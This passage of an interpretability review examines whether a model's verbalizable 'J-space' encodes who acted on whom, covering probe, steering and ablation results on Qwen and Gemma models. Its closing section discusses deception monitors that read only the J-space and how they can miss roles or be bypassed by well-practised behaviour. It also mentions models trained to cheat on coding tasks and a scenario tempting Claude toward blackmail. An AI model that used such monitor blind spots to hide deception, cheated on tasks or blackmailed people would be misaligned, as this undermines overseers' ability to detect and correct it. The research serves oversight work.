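Gurnee and colleagues then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The swap failed most often when the original concept's lens vector was already weak in the activation. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens vectors don't match. The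 evidence that one representation serves many operations is therefore strong for countries but much weaker for the other categories.

The J-space also influences what the model reports far more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers split each concept's vector into a J-space component, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one. Swapping along the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

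In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The J-lens seems less useful in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

### Concepts without roles

A J-space component is a weighted sum of word vectors, so by itself it doesn't show how its concepts are related. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, it doesn't show what connects them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats its contents as "a flat collection of independently active concept vectors". They think the model may well assign roles to these concepts in a way the lens can't show, but they leave the question open.

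Two other observations bear indirectly on whether activations record who acted on whom. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in an invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that a few lens scores are usually much higher than the rest, as expected if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. But a set of discrete symbols can still lack any record of how the symbols relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to describe activations in short phrases built on similar vectors. For a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, it produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". That phrase relates an action to its object, but the relation could have come from the trained model rather than the activations.

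### The sentences and the question

Dawlah and colleagues tested directly whether activations record who acted on whom. They used three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. They grouped the sentences into families of four, in which one noun, the target, appears in each of two roles and each of two positions. Each pair has 50 families in each of four constructions (active and passive, cleft, relative clause, and dative), for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences.

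After each sentence they added a question such as "Who treated someone?", started the answer with "The", and compared the probabilities of the two nouns. An example from their appendix uses "doctor" as the target and "lawyer" as the other noun. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so a positive number means the model favours "doctor".

| Role of "doctor" | Sentence | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
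|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| Agent | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| Patient | The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right. Averaging over position gives +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25.

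The three models named the right noun in most cases: Qwen3.6-27B in 79%, Gemma-3-12B in 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT in 99%. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT has had further training to follow instructions. The researchers read and edited activations at a single layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model.

### Reading the role

They trained linear probes on four versions of each activation: the full residual stream, its J-space component (built from 16 lens vectors), the remainder after removing that component, and a projection onto 16 random directions. The random directions control for size, since a small part of an activation usually contains less information than the whole. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models, where chance is 0.5.

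| Read from | Familiar pairs, last token | Unseen pairs, last token | Unseen pairs, target noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.975–0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Remainder | 0.949–0.984 | 0.281 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random directions | 0.589–0.643 | – | 0.575–0.713 |
| J-space component | 0.573–0.587 | 0.320 | 0.510–0.524 |

On familiar pairs, the role is almost perfectly readable from the full stream but barely readable from the J-space component, which does worse than the random directions in every model. However, the gap is only 0.016 in the two Gemma models, and the random directions and the J-space component are not exactly matched in size. The J-space component may also be harder for a linear probe to use because it is built from the 16 lens vectors that best fit each sentence, while the random directions are the same for every sentence.

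Dawlah and colleagues also tried quadratic probes, which can multiply entries of the activation together, because a linear probe might miss the role in a tensor product representation. At the target noun, these scored 0.522 on the J-space component in Qwen and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B. Adjusting the penalty on large weights raised the J-space score to 0.645 at best, still below the score for the random directions. A poor choice of probe therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores.

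The high scores on the full stream need more caution. Three pairs, four constructions and four sentences per family give only 48 sentence patterns, and a probe with thousands of weights could learn a separate label for each. It could then score well even if the activations recorded only the construction and the order of the nouns. Leaving one construction out of training and testing the probe on it would check for this.

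An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found much less role information in the sentence representations of four language models. Similarity between the representations of two sentences reflected their syntax, not whether they had the same agent and patient, and the study found little evidence of roles in any subset of hidden units. Some attention heads did capture roles reliably, whatever the syntax. The two studies are compatible if roles make up a small part of the activation, because a trained probe can pick out a direction that hardly affects overall similarity.

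The role experiment may also have put the J-space at a disadvantage, because its question comes after the sentence and so can't influence any activation inside it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a property often appears in Claude's J-space only when the task requires it. When they asked, before giving a passage, what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read the passage. It didn't appear when they asked for the next word instead, although the model correctly supplied an adjective. A fairer test would ask who treated whom before giving the sentence, or read the J-space at the point where the model answers.

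Checking whether the J-space component identifies the two nouns would also help. At the tested layer, the strongest lens words included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive" in Gemma-3-27B-IT, and "verb" and "ambiguous" in Qwen, along with meaningless fragments. If "doctor" and "nurse" are also missing, the component isn't a bag of the relevant concepts, and its lack of information about roles is less surprising.

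### A word-specific code or too few words

To test whether the role has a general representation, Dawlah and colleagues trained each probe on two pairs and tested it on the third. At the last token, accuracy on the full stream fell from at least 0.975 to 0.283. This could mean that the models record "the doctor is the agent" and "the driver is the agent" in unrelated ways.

But a probe that had found nothing relevant to the new pair should score about 0.5. Reversing every answer would raise the score from 0.283 to 0.717, so the probe did detect something but applied it the wrong way round. This can happen because the labels at the last token don't specify which of two new nouns is the target. Dawlah and colleagues also attribute the result to the setup, because every version of the activation they compared scored below chance.

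The results at the target noun are more informative, since the label there always means "this noun is the agent". Probes on the full stream scored 0.594 to 0.644 on unseen pairs. A perfect probe at the nouns could reach only about 0.75, so these probes covered 38% to 58% of the distance from chance to that maximum.

This is some evidence against a purely word-specific code, but a simpler cue could explain much of it. A probe that detected only whether "by" came before the second noun would be right 75% of the time on the active and passive sentences. With chance accuracy on the other three constructions, it would score 0.56 overall, or 0.63 if the dative sentences contained the same cue. Separate scores for each construction would show whether the probes detect more than this cue.

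The weak transfer could also mean that two training pairs are too few, and Qwen provides direct evidence for this. On unseen pairs, the probe scored 0.594 with Qwen's full stream and 0.713 with the random directions. A projection of the stream can't contain more information than the stream itself, so the full-stream probe must have missed a pattern in its input, probably by relying on features of the training nouns. This argument doesn't apply to the Gemma models, where the full stream gave slightly better scores than the random directions.

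Too few training words seems the better explanation for the Qwen results, and the Gemma results are inconclusive. Dawlah and colleagues also ran Qwen on six pairs, but the new pairs (lawyer and judge, pilot and nurse, coach and student) reuse "nurse" and "student", so the words of a left-out pair could still appear in training. A decisive test needs dozens of pairs that share no nouns.

### Steering the answer

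The next experiment pushed activations along a direction meant to represent a noun's role. If pushing towards "agent" only makes the model more likely to say "doctor", the log-odds in the example might rise by 1 in all four sentences, leaving the gap between the agent and patient sentences at 10.25. If the push changes the role, it should shrink the gap, because it should have most effect on sentences where the doctor is the patient. Pushing towards "patient" should also shrink the gap, by mainly affecting sentences where the doctor is the agent. The binding score is the average amount by which the two pushes shrink the gap.

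The pushes changed the answers. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way changed the log-odds by +0.94 and pushing the other way changed them by −0.99, compared with −0.01 for a push along a random direction. But the pushes had no more effect on the binding score than a control push along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence, such as "chef". In Gemma-3-27B-IT, at the greatest strength, the score was −0.18 for the real push and −0.22 for the control. In Gemma-3-12B the two scores were −0.01 and −0.03, and in Qwen both were within 0.005 of zero.

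This result is unsurprising given how the researchers found the direction. They averaged the gradient of the score for "doctor" minus the score for the other noun, over sentences with both roles. The J-lens finds a word's vector in a similar way, so the direction should push the model toward the answer "doctor" regardless of the sentence. Subtracting the average activation for patients from the average for agents comes closer to the idea of a role, but at the last token this method produced directions that were too unstable to use.

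A failed check limits the steering result further. To confirm that their edits were strong enough, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", much as Anthropic's team had swapped countries. They required the probability of the other noun to change by at least 0.05, but it changed by only 0.0012 in Qwen, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT.

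The most likely reason is that the edit was too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at every token and over a band of layers. The steering experiment edited one token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model, so later tokens kept whatever they had already copied from "doctor" in earlier layers. When the edited token was a first noun, the model couldn't yet have recorded the noun's role there, because the role depends on later words, so the edit had no recorded role to change. The steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the J-space plays no part in binding. As a better check, Dawlah and colleagues suggest that future work patch in the activation from the sentence with the opposite roles and use its effect as the standard.

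### Removing the J-space

The last experiment removed the parts of an activation that lie along its ten most active lens vectors. Any large deletion might damage the model's answers, so the researchers compared the role question with a recall question about which person in the sentence matches a professional cue. The binding deficit is

(share of the role margin lost) − (share of the recall margin lost)

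where the margin is the average log-odds in favour of the right answer. If the role margin falls from 10 to 7 and the recall margin from 8 to 7.8, the deficit is 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275.

| Model, target noun | Role accuracy before → after | Deficit, J-space | Deficit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 → 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 → 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
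| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 → 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-space component at the target noun clearly damaged binding, while accuracy on the recall question stayed at 0.920. The deficit was between 0.275 and 0.299 across three versions of the lens. One version was the R-lens from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026), which is designed to reduce the errors that build up as the method works backwards through the layers. Removing the component at the last token had almost no effect in any model.

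Dawlah and colleagues count this as a deficit in one model of three. Gemma-3-12B had nearly the same deficit, but they excluded it because the role and recall questions were not equally hard for the model, and recall also got worse. The precaution is reasonable, but the rule concerns accuracy before any deletion, so it is hard to see why the same model passed at the last token and failed at the noun. The random deletion also caused some damage in this model, but much less. It would be fairer to report one clear case and one doubtful case.

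They argue that the positive result shows the method can detect binding, so the absence of an effect elsewhere is real. This argument is most persuasive for Qwen, where deleting the J-space changed the activation about five times as much as the random deletion did and still did little harm. But a test that works in one model may not work in another, which may use its J-space at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions to near zero by deleting the J-space over a range of layers.

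The deficit is also hard to reconcile with the probe results, which show almost no role information in the same component. The J-space may contain something the model needs at later tokens to connect a noun with its role, such as a binding identifier, but not the role itself. The loss of 25 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B-IT could also come mostly from one construction or one of the four sentence types. Reporting errors separately for each construction and sentence type would help distinguish these explanations.

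### Monitors that read only the J-space

A program that monitors a model for signs of deception could read the model's J-space with little computation. Dawlah and colleagues infer that such a monitor would respond similarly whether the model intends to deceive its user or the user intends to deceive the model, since both cases involve the same concepts. It could miss a difference that the model represents elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also do not call J-space monitoring sufficient, partly because well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space.

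The inference holds for a monitor that receives only an unordered list of words. A monitor that also records where the words appear might do better. In models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens most often at the "I" that opened the model's reply, which is a clue to who is deceiving. A tester could compare such replies with matched texts in which the model describes someone else's deception, to find out how far position can replace an explicit record of roles.
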